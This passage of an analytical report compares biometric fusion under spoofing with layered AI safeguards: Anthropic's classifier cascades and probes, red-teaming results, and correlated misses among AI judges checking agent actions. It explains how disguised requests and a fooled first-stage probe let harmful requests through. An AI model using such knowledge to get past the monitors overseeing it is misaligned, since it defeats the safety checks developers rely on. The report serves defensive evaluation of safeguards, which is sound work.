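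The sum rule spread the risk more evenly between fingerprints and faces. It accepted 28.4% of the more effective fingerprint forgeries and 15.6% of the more effective face forgeries. But its threshold also rejected 17.4% of genuine clients, compared with 5.5% for the likelihood ratio rule, so part of its better result against forged fingerprints came from rejecting more people overall.

Akhtar also tested impostors who forged both traits. The fused systems accepted them less often than either matcher would have alone, which supports the belief that combining traits makes an attack harder. But the protection was still poor. In one test with the likelihood ratio rule, the false acceptance rate rose from 0.31% for ordinary impostors to 55% for those with two imperfect forgeries.

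The case for assuming perfect forgeries is largely practical. A designer needs only the genuine and impostor scores already available from building the system, and doesn't have to collect forgeries. The assumption also allows for future attackers who are better than today's. According to Akhtar, the assumption may be reasonable for flat images of faces, as Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju discussed. But when they tried some real fingerprint forgeries, the scores differed significantly from genuine ones.

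How accurate the assumption is depends on the trait and the forgery. In a 2016 study, Biggio and colleagues compared the scores of several known kinds of forgery. On average, the most effective face forgeries scored 91% of the way from impostors to genuine clients, compared with only 40% for the most effective fingerprint forgeries. These percentages depended mainly on the kind of forgery and changed little between sensors or matchers.

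Assuming that forgeries are perfect can also lead to a worse design. Biggio and colleagues tested a version of the likelihood ratio rule that made this assumption, and it accepted 49.8% of real fingerprint forgeries on average, compared with 37.8% for the ordinary version. Results varied widely between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but there was no sign that the modified rule was safer against the attack it was designed to resist.

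The results with real forgeries settle the original question, since one imperfect forgery was often enough to fool the combined system. Perfect forgeries are still a useful stress test, especially for faces, but they poorly predict how often today's fingerprint forgeries will succeed.

### Results at the same false rejection rate

In the 2016 study, Biggio and colleagues set every fusion rule to reject 2% of genuine clients, which makes the comparison fairer than in tests that fix the false acceptance rate. They used forgeries of 500 fingers and 50 people's faces from two collections they had not used to build their model of forged scores. As in the earlier studies, they paired faces and fingers at random to make virtual clients. They trained the rules on 40% of these clients and tested them on the rest, in 25 runs with different pairings and splits.

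The table gives the average share of impostors accepted, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Rule | No forgery | Forged fingerprint only | Forged face only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 23.2% ± 14.4 | 15.3% ± 14.0 |
| Product | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 23.4% ± 15.9 | 4.9% ± 6.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 37.8% ± 21.6 | 3.1% ± 4.6 |
| Minimum | 3.8% ± 4.0 | 53.5% ± 25.6 | 9.3% ± 13.8 |

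Three of the rules accepted almost no ordinary impostors and then accepted between 23% and 38% of those with a forged finger.

The large standard deviations mean that a system with an average rate of 23% could have a much higher or lower rate for a particular set of clients. The 25 runs also reused the same faces and fingers, so they aren't independent. The difference between the sum and product rules against forged fingerprints is far too small to matter, and the ranking of the rules against forged faces is uncertain. The rise from nearly zero to more than 20% is much harder to attribute to variation between runs.

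The product rule did well overall, matching the sum rule against forged fingerprints and accepting about a third as many forged faces. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the shape of its acceptance region, which fits more closely around the scores of genuine clients, so an impostor with one high score and one very low score tends to fall outside it. They caution that the rule may do well only when scores are distributed as they were in this study.

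### Why the minimum rule did badly

Of the four rules, the minimum rule accepted the most ordinary impostors and the most people with forged fingerprints, even though it seems the strictest because it requires a good score on every trait. Biggio and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and attribute it to some genuine clients who score badly on one trait, whom the rule rejects however well they do on the other. To keep false rejections down to 2%, the designer has to lower the threshold, which lets in more impostors.

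Under the minimum rule, an impostor with a forged finger is accepted only if their own face also reaches the threshold. The rule accepted 53.5% of these impostors, so on average at least 53.5% of impostors' own faces must have passed. The face check had become so lenient that it stopped fewer than half of impostors, and the system depended heavily on the fingerprint.

In the worked example, by contrast, the face matcher was as accurate as the fingerprint matcher and rejected 75% of impostors who presented their own faces. The AND rule in the example also had a suitable threshold for each trait. The minimum rule is an AND rule that uses the same threshold for both traits. Sharing a threshold makes no difference when the matchers are identical, but it can matter a great deal when they aren't.

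Suppose, for example, that genuine clients now average 2 on the face matcher and 4 on the fingerprint matcher, while impostors still average 0 on both. An AND rule with separate thresholds can require at least −0.32 for the face and 1.68 for the fingerprint. The minimum rule has to use the same threshold for both, and it can be no higher than about −0.05 without rejecting too many genuine faces. That is below the average score of an impostor's own finger, so the fingerprint check loses most of its value.

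| Share of impostors accepted, with 2% false rejections | Sum rule | AND rule, separate thresholds | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgery | 1.4% | 2.9% | 27.2% |
| Fingerprint forged a third of the way to genuine | 10.6% | 23.0% | 47.8% |
| Fingerprint forged perfectly | 73.9% | 62.1% | 52.1% |

The minimum rule accepts the fewest impostors when the forgery is perfect but the most when it is partial. The fingerprint forgeries in the 2016 tests scored on average about 32% of the way to genuine, so the middle row is the closer comparison. In that row, the sum rule accepts far fewer impostors than the minimum rule, as it did in the real results.

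The example greatly exaggerates the minimum rule's errors when nothing is forged, and it assumes that every forgery falls short by a similar amount. Biggio and colleagues found that forged fingerprints more often had mixed results, with many scoring no better than an impostor's own finger and some scoring like genuine ones. The example still shows that the advantage of requiring every check to pass depends on well-chosen thresholds, a reasonably accurate remaining check and forgeries good enough to exploit the sum rule.

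### Why the more accurate trait mattered more

Forging the fingerprint did more damage than forging the face under all four rules in the 2016 tests, even though the fingerprint matcher was more accurate. Akhtar and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the NIST scores. They explained that an impostor who forges the fingerprint has only the weaker face matcher left to get past, while one who forges the face must still get past the fingerprint matcher.

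A fusion rule that gives more weight to the better matcher strengthens this effect. In the example with averages of 2 and 4, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

2s₁ + 4s₂ − 10,

so each point on the fingerprint counts twice as much as a point on the face. This is the right weighting against ordinary impostors, and it reduces their acceptance rate from 1.4% under the sum rule to 0.8%. It also reduces the success of a perfect face forgery from 21.9% to 6.4%. But a perfect fingerprint forgery now succeeds 87.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% under the sum rule.

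The real forgeries followed the same pattern. Moving from the sum rule to the likelihood ratio rule reduced the average acceptance rate of forged faces from 15.3% to 3.1% but raised that of forged fingerprints from 23.2% to 37.8%. The likelihood ratio rule relied more on the fingerprint, which worked well unless the fingerprint was forged.

The quality of the forgery can matter more than the accuracy of the trait. Biggio and colleagues also simulated the most effective known forgeries of each trait. The forged faces scored much closer to genuine ones than the forged fingerprints did. Under the sum rule, the system accepted 39.5% of impostors with such a face and 31.8% of those with such a fingerprint. Under the likelihood ratio rule, it accepted 51.8% and 41.8%. A forger who could copy a face this well would have done better to attack it, even though the face was the less accurate trait.

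## How AI safeguards are connected, and which biometric results carry over

The forgery results depend on how a biometric system combines its checks, so applying them to AI requires knowing how developers connect their classifiers. Anthropic has published several designs in enough detail to follow a request through each one. Some connections are vetoes, some combine scores, and others are early exits, where one check can clear a request so that the next check never runs.

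### Separate input and output classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put two classifiers around a Claude model. They trained both on examples that a language model had generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The input classifier checks the prompt. If the prompt passes, the model starts to answer, and at every token (a word or part of a word) the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

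The safeguards follow a veto rule, because either classifier can stop a request and so can the model by refusing. Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to protect the output classifier by blocking prompts that ask for an answer in a disguised form the output classifier might not recognise.

Anthropic tested the design by paying outsiders to attack it, a practice called red-teaming. Sharma and colleagues then took a random sample of the attackers' prompts and added the layers one at a time.

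| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Trained refusals | about 14% |
| Trained refusals and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had got past everything else. Even on an unprotected model, only 16% worked, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions so heavily to get past the classifiers that the answers no longer contained what they wanted.

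About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for any product.

A later version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues chose its two thresholds together, looking for the pair that caught the most attacks while keeping the whole system's false refusals within fixed limits. In automated tests, this version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to below 5%. The system that people attacked for thousands of hours was therefore not the one with the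 tolerable refusal rate.

A programming error explained one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in the original design. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a prompt so that no part of it looked harmful. Others had the model word its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the prompt. Each classifier checked only the prompt or only the answer, but the harm was visible only when the two were read together. Adding more filters of either kind would not have fixed this.

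Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then keeps scoring as the model writes, reading each new piece of the answer together with the prompt. The model can still refuse, so the veto rule still applies, but with one fewer layer.

An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got answers to all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find. Attackers found four such attacks on the older pair, after 27 hours on average.

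Removing a layer can therefore make a stack safer if the remaining layer receives more information. But the change increased computation by 50%, because a larger model now had to process every answer.

### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier, about a third of the size, in front of the main one, an arrangement called a cascade. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes any it flags as suspicious to the main classifier, which blocks or allows them. All other exchanges go through.

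The small classifier doesn't refuse requests itself, so many false alarms are acceptable. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks they already had. At that threshold, it sent about 10% of ordinary traffic to the larger classifier. The cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. A good part of that saving came from newer, more efficient classifiers, since the updated large classifier alone would have cut compute to a third.

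### Probes and a combined score

The latest design in the paper replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the activations of the model that is writing the answer. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. It needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

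The system blocks an answer as soon as its score crosses the threshold, so a single odd token could cause a false refusal. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A weighted average of the two scores worked better than either alone, but the researchers chose the weights on the same data they used to measure the gain.

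In the production version, the probe clears an exchange if its score is low. Otherwise the system runs the Haiku classifier and computes

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier,

where each z is a raw score before its conversion into a probability. It blocks the exchange if the total is too high. The design therefore has an early exit followed by score fusion, and neither part has a veto of its own. The model's refusals still do.

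| Design | How the classifiers combine | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Veto | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Single classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Early exit | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then combined score | Early exit, then fused score | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

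The vulnerability counts are small. If the exchange classifier were exactly as vulnerable as the older pair, a result at least this good would still occur about one time in four. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs taken together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in their favour only about 4% of the time. Anthropic also changed the tests for the two cascades. It raised the top reward, replaced four of the eight questions and gave attackers sample questions with marking schemes, all of which should have made attacks easier to find. Skilled attackers working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

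The clearest gain in Cunningham and colleagues' final system is that it uses less computation. They compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement over that baseline is modest. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier did. These figures count every refusal, including correct ones, so the false refusal rates are lower.

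### What an early exit gives away

In a cascade, a harmful request gets through if the first stage clears it, and also if the first stage escalates it and the second stage clears it. This is the OR rule from the earlier arithmetic. If the first stage clears a share m₁ of harmful requests and the second clears a share m₂ of those it receives, the miss rate is

m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂.

This miss rate is at least m₁. If the first stage clears 2% of harmful requests, the miss rate is 2% even with a perfect second stage. Under a veto rule, the same stages would miss only m₁m₂, because the second would also check the requests the first had cleared.

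Developers accept this because the OR rule keeps false refusals low. A cascade blocks a legitimate request only when both stages flag it, so each stage can be much stricter than under a veto.

This comparison of the arrangements uses the two independent, equally accurate detectors from the earlier example. Together they are again allowed to refuse 2% of legitimate requests. In the cascades, the first detector escalates 10% of legitimate requests. A detector counts as fooled if it gives disguised harmful requests the same range of scores as legitimate ones.

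| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed, no disguise | Missed if the first detector is fooled | Missed if the second detector is fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 6.2% | 25% | 25% |
| Early exit, then the second detector alone | 5.8% | 90% | 81% |
| Early exit, then the sum of both scores | 4.6% | 90% | 41% |
| Sum of both scores for every request | 1.4% | 47% | 47% |

When requests aren't disguised, the cascades do slightly better than the veto and run the second detector on only a tenth of legitimate traffic. Once an attacker can fool one detector, the cascades do far worse than the veto. Using the sum of both scores at the second stage halves the damage when the second detector is fooled, because a high score from the first still counts. It makes no difference when the first detector is fooled, because 90% of the disguised requests never reach the second stage.

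This suggests that a developer with spare computing power should use it to escalate more traffic. In Anthropic's production design, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the classifier that checked them accounted for nearly all of the computation. Doubling that share would roughly double the computation, to about 7% of what the original pair of classifiers used. Lowering the probe's threshold to escalate more traffic would catch some harmful requests that it now lets through, but would do little against an attacker who could make the probe's score as low as they liked.

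### Later deployments

Anthropic was still using a cascade in September 2026. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. The probe's verdict and that of a separate language model then together determine whether to block the conversation.

This probe and the first classifier in OpenAI's scan look for a topic, while the probe that Cunningham and colleagues described looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter sends a larger share of legitimate work to the next stage, but an attacker who wants to avoid that stage has to hide what the whole conversation is about. That is probably harder than making a request on a sensitive topic look innocent.

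On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a flagged request to Fable 5.1 goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. A user whose request is flagged by mistake therefore gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Rerouting also limits the protection a correct flag provides, because the person asking still gets whatever Opus 4.8 will provide.

These fallbacks were common enough that Anthropic made a change to reduce them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic has also made its safeguards stricter. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes how, after someone reported a way past the safeguards, the company trained a classifier to block a particular behaviour, even though that behaviour involved only routine defensive work.

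The current release keeps the same division between Fable and Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Serial fusion in biometrics

Biometric engineers have also built cascades, which they call serial fusion. The systems in the previous section were parallel, meaning they collected every trait and then combined the scores. In *Serial fusion of multi-modal biometric systems*, Marcialis, Mastinu and Roli (2024) describe a system that collects and checks one trait at a time. It accepts the person at once if the first score is above an upper threshold, and rejects them if the score is below a lower threshold. If the score is in between, the system moves on to the next trait. The last matcher must either accept or reject the person.

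The aim is to let most genuine clients in after one trait while making impostors present all of them. The designer therefore sets each upper threshold so high that no impostor in the training data reaches it, and each lower threshold so low that no genuine client falls below it. If the matchers are independent, the false acceptance rate of a system with N matchers is then

FAR = L₁ × L₂ × … × L_(N−1) × FAR_N,

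where L is the share of impostors who score above a matcher's lower threshold and so go on to the next one. The last matcher sets the final trade-off between the two errors, so Marcialis and colleagues recommend putting the most accurate one there. In their test on the NIST scores, a chain of three matchers beat the best single matcher in either order, but it did better with the best matcher last. Anthropic's cascades also put the more capable classifier last, for reasons of cost.

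The upper threshold assumes that impostors rarely reach it, which isn't true of good forgers. Suppose the first matcher separates genuine clients from impostors by three standard deviations, as in the earlier examples, and the system immediately accepts anyone whose score only 1 ordinary impostor in 1,000 would reach. It then accepts 46% of genuine clients after a single trait, but also 46% of people with a perfect forgery of that trait, whom the second matcher never examines. Lowering the threshold to accept more genuine clients early would also let in more of these forgers.

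When the best matcher comes last, serial fusion can be even less robust than parallel fusion against an impostor who forges only the trait that matcher checks. The earlier example with a weak face matcher and a strong fingerprint matcher suggests why. If the face check rejects only 1 genuine client in 1,000 and immediately accepts only 1 impostor in 1,000, it passes 86% of impostors on to the fingerprint matcher, which decides alone. With 2% false rejections overall, a perfect fake finger succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 73.9% under the sum rule, where a poor face score still counts against the impostor.

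When an impostor forges every trait, serial fusion can be the more robust of the two. This advantage must depend on the forgeries being imperfect, because any system would accept perfect copies of every trait as often as it accepts the real ones.

In *Evaluation of serial and parallel multibiometric systems under spoofing attacks*, Roli, Fumera and Marcialis (2012) tested both arrangements with real forgeries of faces and fingerprints. Both were vulnerable to a single forged trait, though serial fusion could offer a good compromise between accuracy, speed and resistance to forgery. So exiting early isn't always the worse choice for biometric systems.

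### Separate sensors and a single request

A forger at a face-and-fingerprint terminal controls two separate inputs. They can press a fake finger on one sensor and show their own face to the other, and the fake finger doesn't affect the face score. Fusion rules let an impostor leave one trait unforged, so the old belief that an impostor must forge every trait was wrong.

Every filter that reads an AI system's prompt receives the same text, so rewording a request to get past one filter changes the input to all the others. An attacker can't fool one layer and present something genuine to the next. Under a veto rule, the same text has to pass every layer, so the belief that failed in biometrics is closer to the truth for AI safeguards.

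The model must also understand the disguised text well enough to give a useful answer, and disguises make that harder. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers and measured their effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but scored 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under the other. A fake finger has no such drawback, because once the sensor accepts it, the impostor gets everything the owner would. Still, the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers may find other disguises that harm the answer less.

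The output classifier reads text that the attacker didn't write, and a two-sensor biometric terminal has no equivalent check. To get past the classifier, the attacker has to get the model to write something harmful that doesn't look harmful. Models are good at following instructions about style and format, so the attacker does have some indirect control over the output. The attacker has less control over the model's activations, which can be influenced only through the text. A model may be unable to interpret a dangerous request well enough to answer it without producing activations that a probe can detect.

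Sending a single request through every layer also has an advantage for attackers. One well-chosen rewording might fool the input filter, the model and the output classifier together, particularly if their developer trained them on similar examples. A forger who wants to beat two biometric matchers has to make a fake finger and a fake face, and skill at one helps little with the other. The attacker's task can be much harder or much easier than the forger's, depending on how alike the layers are.

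A fingerprint reader that also checks for fakes is a closer parallel, because both checks examine the same finger. A fake has to pass as a live finger in one check and match the owner's print in the other. Micheletto and Marcialis (2024) note in *Balancing Accuracy and Error Rates in Fingerprint Verification Systems Under Presentation Attacks* that most researchers design and test such fake detectors without the matcher they will work with. When engineers combine the two, the most commonly reported problem is that catching more fakes means rejecting more genuine users. AI developers have the same problem when they stack filters.

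### Which conclusions survive

The arithmetic of the AND and OR rules carries over to AI safeguards because it depends only on which combinations of decisions let a request through. When an impostor forges a finger, the face matcher's error rate stays the same, so a designer can calculate the remaining protection from ordinary test results. But a request reworded to fool one AI layer may be easier or harder for the next layer to catch, so the calculation must use the remaining layer's miss rate on requests that have already beaten the others. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, for example, about a quarter of the attacks that got past the input classifier and the model also got past the output classifier.

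The danger that one score will offset another carries over only to systems that combine scores, so it applies to the later design but not to the original pair of classifiers. The later design weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45, so the classifier's score must rise by 1.2 points for every point that a disguise takes off the probe's score to keep the total from falling. An attacker who lowered the probe's score by three points, while keeping it above the level for escalation, could succeed even if the classifier rated the exchange harmful with fairly high confidence.

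In the earlier example, adding a fingerprint check to a face system made it less secure against people who could forge only fingerprints. A cascade can have the same effect. Putting a probe in front of a good classifier, instead of running the classifier on everything, helps only attackers who can fool the probe. Adding a veto layer can't reduce security in this way as long as the other layers' thresholds don't change.

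The acceptance rates from the spoofing studies can't be used to estimate how often a disguised request would succeed. The 23% and 38% of people that a fusion rule let in with a fake finger depend on the particular matchers, forgeries and thresholds, and on the impostor not faking the face as well.

In the tests by Biggio and colleagues, forged fingerprints did more damage than forged faces because the system relied more on the fingerprint matcher. That reason carries over to AI safeguards. Anthropic's production design relies most on the probe, which has slightly more weight than the classifier in the combined score and alone decides whether the classifier runs. The probe's failure would therefore let the most through, although it uses by far the least compute of any check in the design.

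## When layers miss the same cases

Most of the calculations so far have treated layers as independent, but a harmful request that is hard for one layer to recognise may be hard for the next one too.

### The correlation formula

If two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful cases, the share that gets past both is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first part, p₁p₂, is the rate at which both layers would miss a case if they were independent. The rest depends on φ, the miss correlation. To find φ, a researcher gives each layer a 1 for every case it misses and a 0 for every case it catches, then calculates the ordinary correlation between the two lists. A positive φ means more cases get past both layers than would if the layers were independent.

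For the two AI judges in Yang's study, which each missed 10.5% of the dangerous agent actions and jointly missed 5.2%, solving the formula for φ gives

φ = (0.0518 − 0.0110) / (0.105 × 0.895) ≈ 0.43.

The same correlation increases the share of cases that get past both layers by a larger factor when the layers are better. With a φ of 0.43, if two layers each miss 10% of cases, 4.9% get past both. That is about five times the 1% a developer would calculate by multiplying the miss rates as if the layers were independent. If each layer misses only 1%, 0.44% get past both, 44 times the calculated 0.01%.

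Correlated misses also weaken the case for splitting a false refusal budget. In the earlier example with a 2% budget, one detector missed 17.2% of harmful requests and two independent ones missed 6.2%. With a φ of 0.43, the pair would miss 14.3%. Above a φ of about 0.58, the pair would miss more than the single detector. These figures assume that the two detectors' false refusals are independent. If those overlapped too, each detector could be stricter within the same budget.

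A second layer can add nothing even when φ is moderate, because φ can reach 1 only when both layers have the same miss rate. If one layer misses 5% of cases and the other 20%, φ can't exceed 0.46. At that value, the weaker layer misses every case the stronger one misses, so adding it catches nothing more.

OpenAI's checks on prompts and answers for GPT-5.6 were close to this limit in cybersecurity. Two independent checks with the same miss rates would both have missed 5.1% of the difficult cases, but the whole system missed 19.4%. If the system catches a case whenever either check does, φ is 0.82, and the maximum for those miss rates is 0.87. In biology, φ is 0.39.

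### Why separately built programs fail together

Software engineers met this problem decades ago. Some hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently and published the results in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

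Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases, and 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 126 cases in which more than one failed. There were 1,255 such cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

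About half of the faults turned up in more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Using students from two universities didn't prevent this, since all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Testing may also remove unusual mistakes and leave common ones, in which case debugging would improve each program while making the remaining faults more alike.

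The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But the most experienced real-time programmer also wrote a program that shared several faults with other programs.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which programs are more likely to fail on some inputs than on others. This variation is enough to make separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never influence each other.

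Yang's two judges often missed the same dangerous actions, possibly because some are harder to catch than others. Suppose a tenth of the dangerous actions are hard to catch, and each judge misses 71% of those but only 3.8% of the rest. Suppose also that the judges' errors are independent within each group. Each judge then misses 10.5% of the actions overall, and both miss 5.2%, as in the study.

Littlewood and Miller showed that using different methods to write the programs makes joint failures less likely, and can in theory make them rarer than if the programs failed independently. In the example, if a different tenth of the actions were hard for each judge, each would still miss 10.5%, but only 0.7% would get past both, compared with 1.1% if the judges failed independently.

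It is hard to tell how much real systems benefit from this. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) concluded in *Modelling software design diversity* that engineers can't assume software versions fail independently and have to assess how dependent they are, which is difficult.

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) apply the same reasoning to two systems that watch a network for intruders. Designers who only keep the two apart, for instance by running them on separate machines, can at best hope that they fail independently. To do better, designers have to choose a second system that is especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the first, so the two best detectors may not make the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring miss rates for each category of attack, since two detectors with the same average miss rate can have very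 different weaknesses.

### Rules and AI judges

Yang measured how often different checks on AI agents' actions miss the same cases. Such agents can delete a database or publish a password in one step. The study used 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked, 379 were acceptable and 180 deserved a warning. A rule layer compared the text of each action with 174 patterns. Four AI judges (GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) read the same actions. Each layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.

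Nobody in the study adapted the actions to get past the checks, so the results apply to a fixed set of cases. The correlation between the layers' misses could be quite different under adaptive attack.

Yang expresses each result as a number of equivalent layers, meaning how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate. The formula is

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For the two judges that each missed 10.5%, g is 0.105. One such layer would miss 10.5% and two independent ones would miss 1.1%. The observed 5.2% is what 1.32 layers would miss, because 0.105 raised to the power 1.32 is about 0.052.

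The scale can give too high a value when one layer is much better than the other. If two layers miss 1% and 25% of cases, and the weaker one misses every case the stronger one misses, the formula gives 1.5 layers even though the weaker layer adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value alongside each result. For most of the pairs below, that lowest value is close to 1.

The table uses Yang's strict definition, which counts an action sent for review as missed because nothing has yet stopped it.

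| Stack | Missed by each layer alone, of 560 | Missed by all layers | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 61 and 107 | 53 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 55 and 61 | 27 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 55 and 107 | 32 | 1.44 |
| All four judges | 55 to 107 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Haiku | 78 and 76 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and Opus | 78 and 61 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 55 to 107 | 2 | 2.77 |

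Any two judges together were equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, while the rule layer and one judge were equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09. The median φ was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.01 for pairs that included the rule layer.

GPT-5.5 and Opus were the two most accurate layers, but 27 dangerous actions got past both. Replacing GPT-5.5 with the less accurate rule layer reduced the number to seven, which is the situation Littlewood and Strigini described. The rule layer paired with any one judge also missed fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together.

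Using judges from different companies helped little. The pairs that included GPT-5.5 did only slightly better than the pairs of Claude models, and Yang had no record of exactly how the GPT-5.5 answers had been collected. A judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek was tested on two of the three sets of actions with better records, and pairing it with any of the others was equivalent to no more than 1.34 layers. The same actions may be hard for judges from different companies.

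Yang could not determine how much of the correlation came from shared difficulty. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the definition of a miss and on which other layers were used to measure difficulty. Disguised commands didn't seem to cause the correlation, since actions with encoded or indirect commands got past two judges together less often than other actions did. But this is weak evidence, because very few of the disguised actions got past two judges at all.

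The correlations changed less than the miss rates when Yang repeated the test with other versions of the Claude models. Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21, counting reviews as catches, but pairs of judges were still equivalent to only 1.20 to 1.37 layers under the strict definition. Updating a judge may therefore make it much more accurate while its remaining misses still overlap with those of the other judges.

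The evidence that rules and judges fail independently is weaker than the evidence that judges fail together. Yang found no correlation between the rule layer's misses and the judges' misses, but most pairs missed too few of the same cases to exclude one. The rule layer also had an advantage on these cases, because its developers had tuned it on one of the three sets and added rules after seeing what it missed in another.

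On a different research team's collection of risky commands, every layer missed most of the cases, and pairs that included the rule layer were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. They still did better than pairs of judges. Combining rules with a judge is therefore likely to be better than combining two judges, but 1.86 to 2.09 layers is probably too optimistic for a stack that faces unfamiliar cases.

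### Accuracy and added protection

The rule layer missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of the two sets its developers had used to improve it. In the third set, which covered areas such as cloud accounts and software supply chains, it missed 46 of 87 (52.9%). These misses involved no attacker and happened because the rules hadn't been written for those areas.

An independent layer isn't much use if it misses more than half of what it should catch. If a judge misses 10.5% of cases, adding an independent rule layer that misses 52.9% leaves a joint miss rate of 5.6%. Adding the other judge from the first example instead left 5.2%, even though the two judges were strongly correlated. The rule layer would be a much better addition on familiar cases, but on unfamiliar ones the two options are about equally effective.

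The results of Yang's direct comparisons between stacks also depended on the set of cases. On the largest set, stacks that paired the rules with a judge beat pairs of judges in all 12 comparisons under the strict definition. On the unfamiliar set, they did so in only one of 12.

Improving a layer can also leave the stack no better. When developers added a pack of rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. The new rules caught 17 dangerous actions that the old ones had missed. But all four judges had already caught 15 of these, and every group of three judges included at least one that had caught each of the other two, so the new rules stopped no additional dangerous actions in a stack with three or more judges.

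By contrast, the original rule layer caught 17 to 28 actions that a stack of three judges had missed, depending on which three, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. Even a crude blocklist that missed 86% of dangerous actions caught two or three that all three judges had missed.

These results are a good reason to test a proposed layer on the cases the existing stack misses. A vendor's figure for the layer alone can't show how many of those cases it would catch. If the judges fail, the cloud rules would be the only layer to catch some actions, so they might still be worth having.

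### Counting an escalation as a catch

The strict definition matters most for GPT-5.5, which requested a review for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The other layers each did so between 2 and 17 times. GPT-5.5 looks by far the most accurate judge if reviews count as catches, but only slightly better than Opus if they don't.

Counting requests for review as catches also made GPT-5.5 look fairly independent of the other judges. Its φ with each of them was between 0.15 and 0.25, compared with at least 0.33 under the strict definition. Eight of the 21 catches that GPT-5.5 seemed to add to those of the three Claude judges were requests for review.

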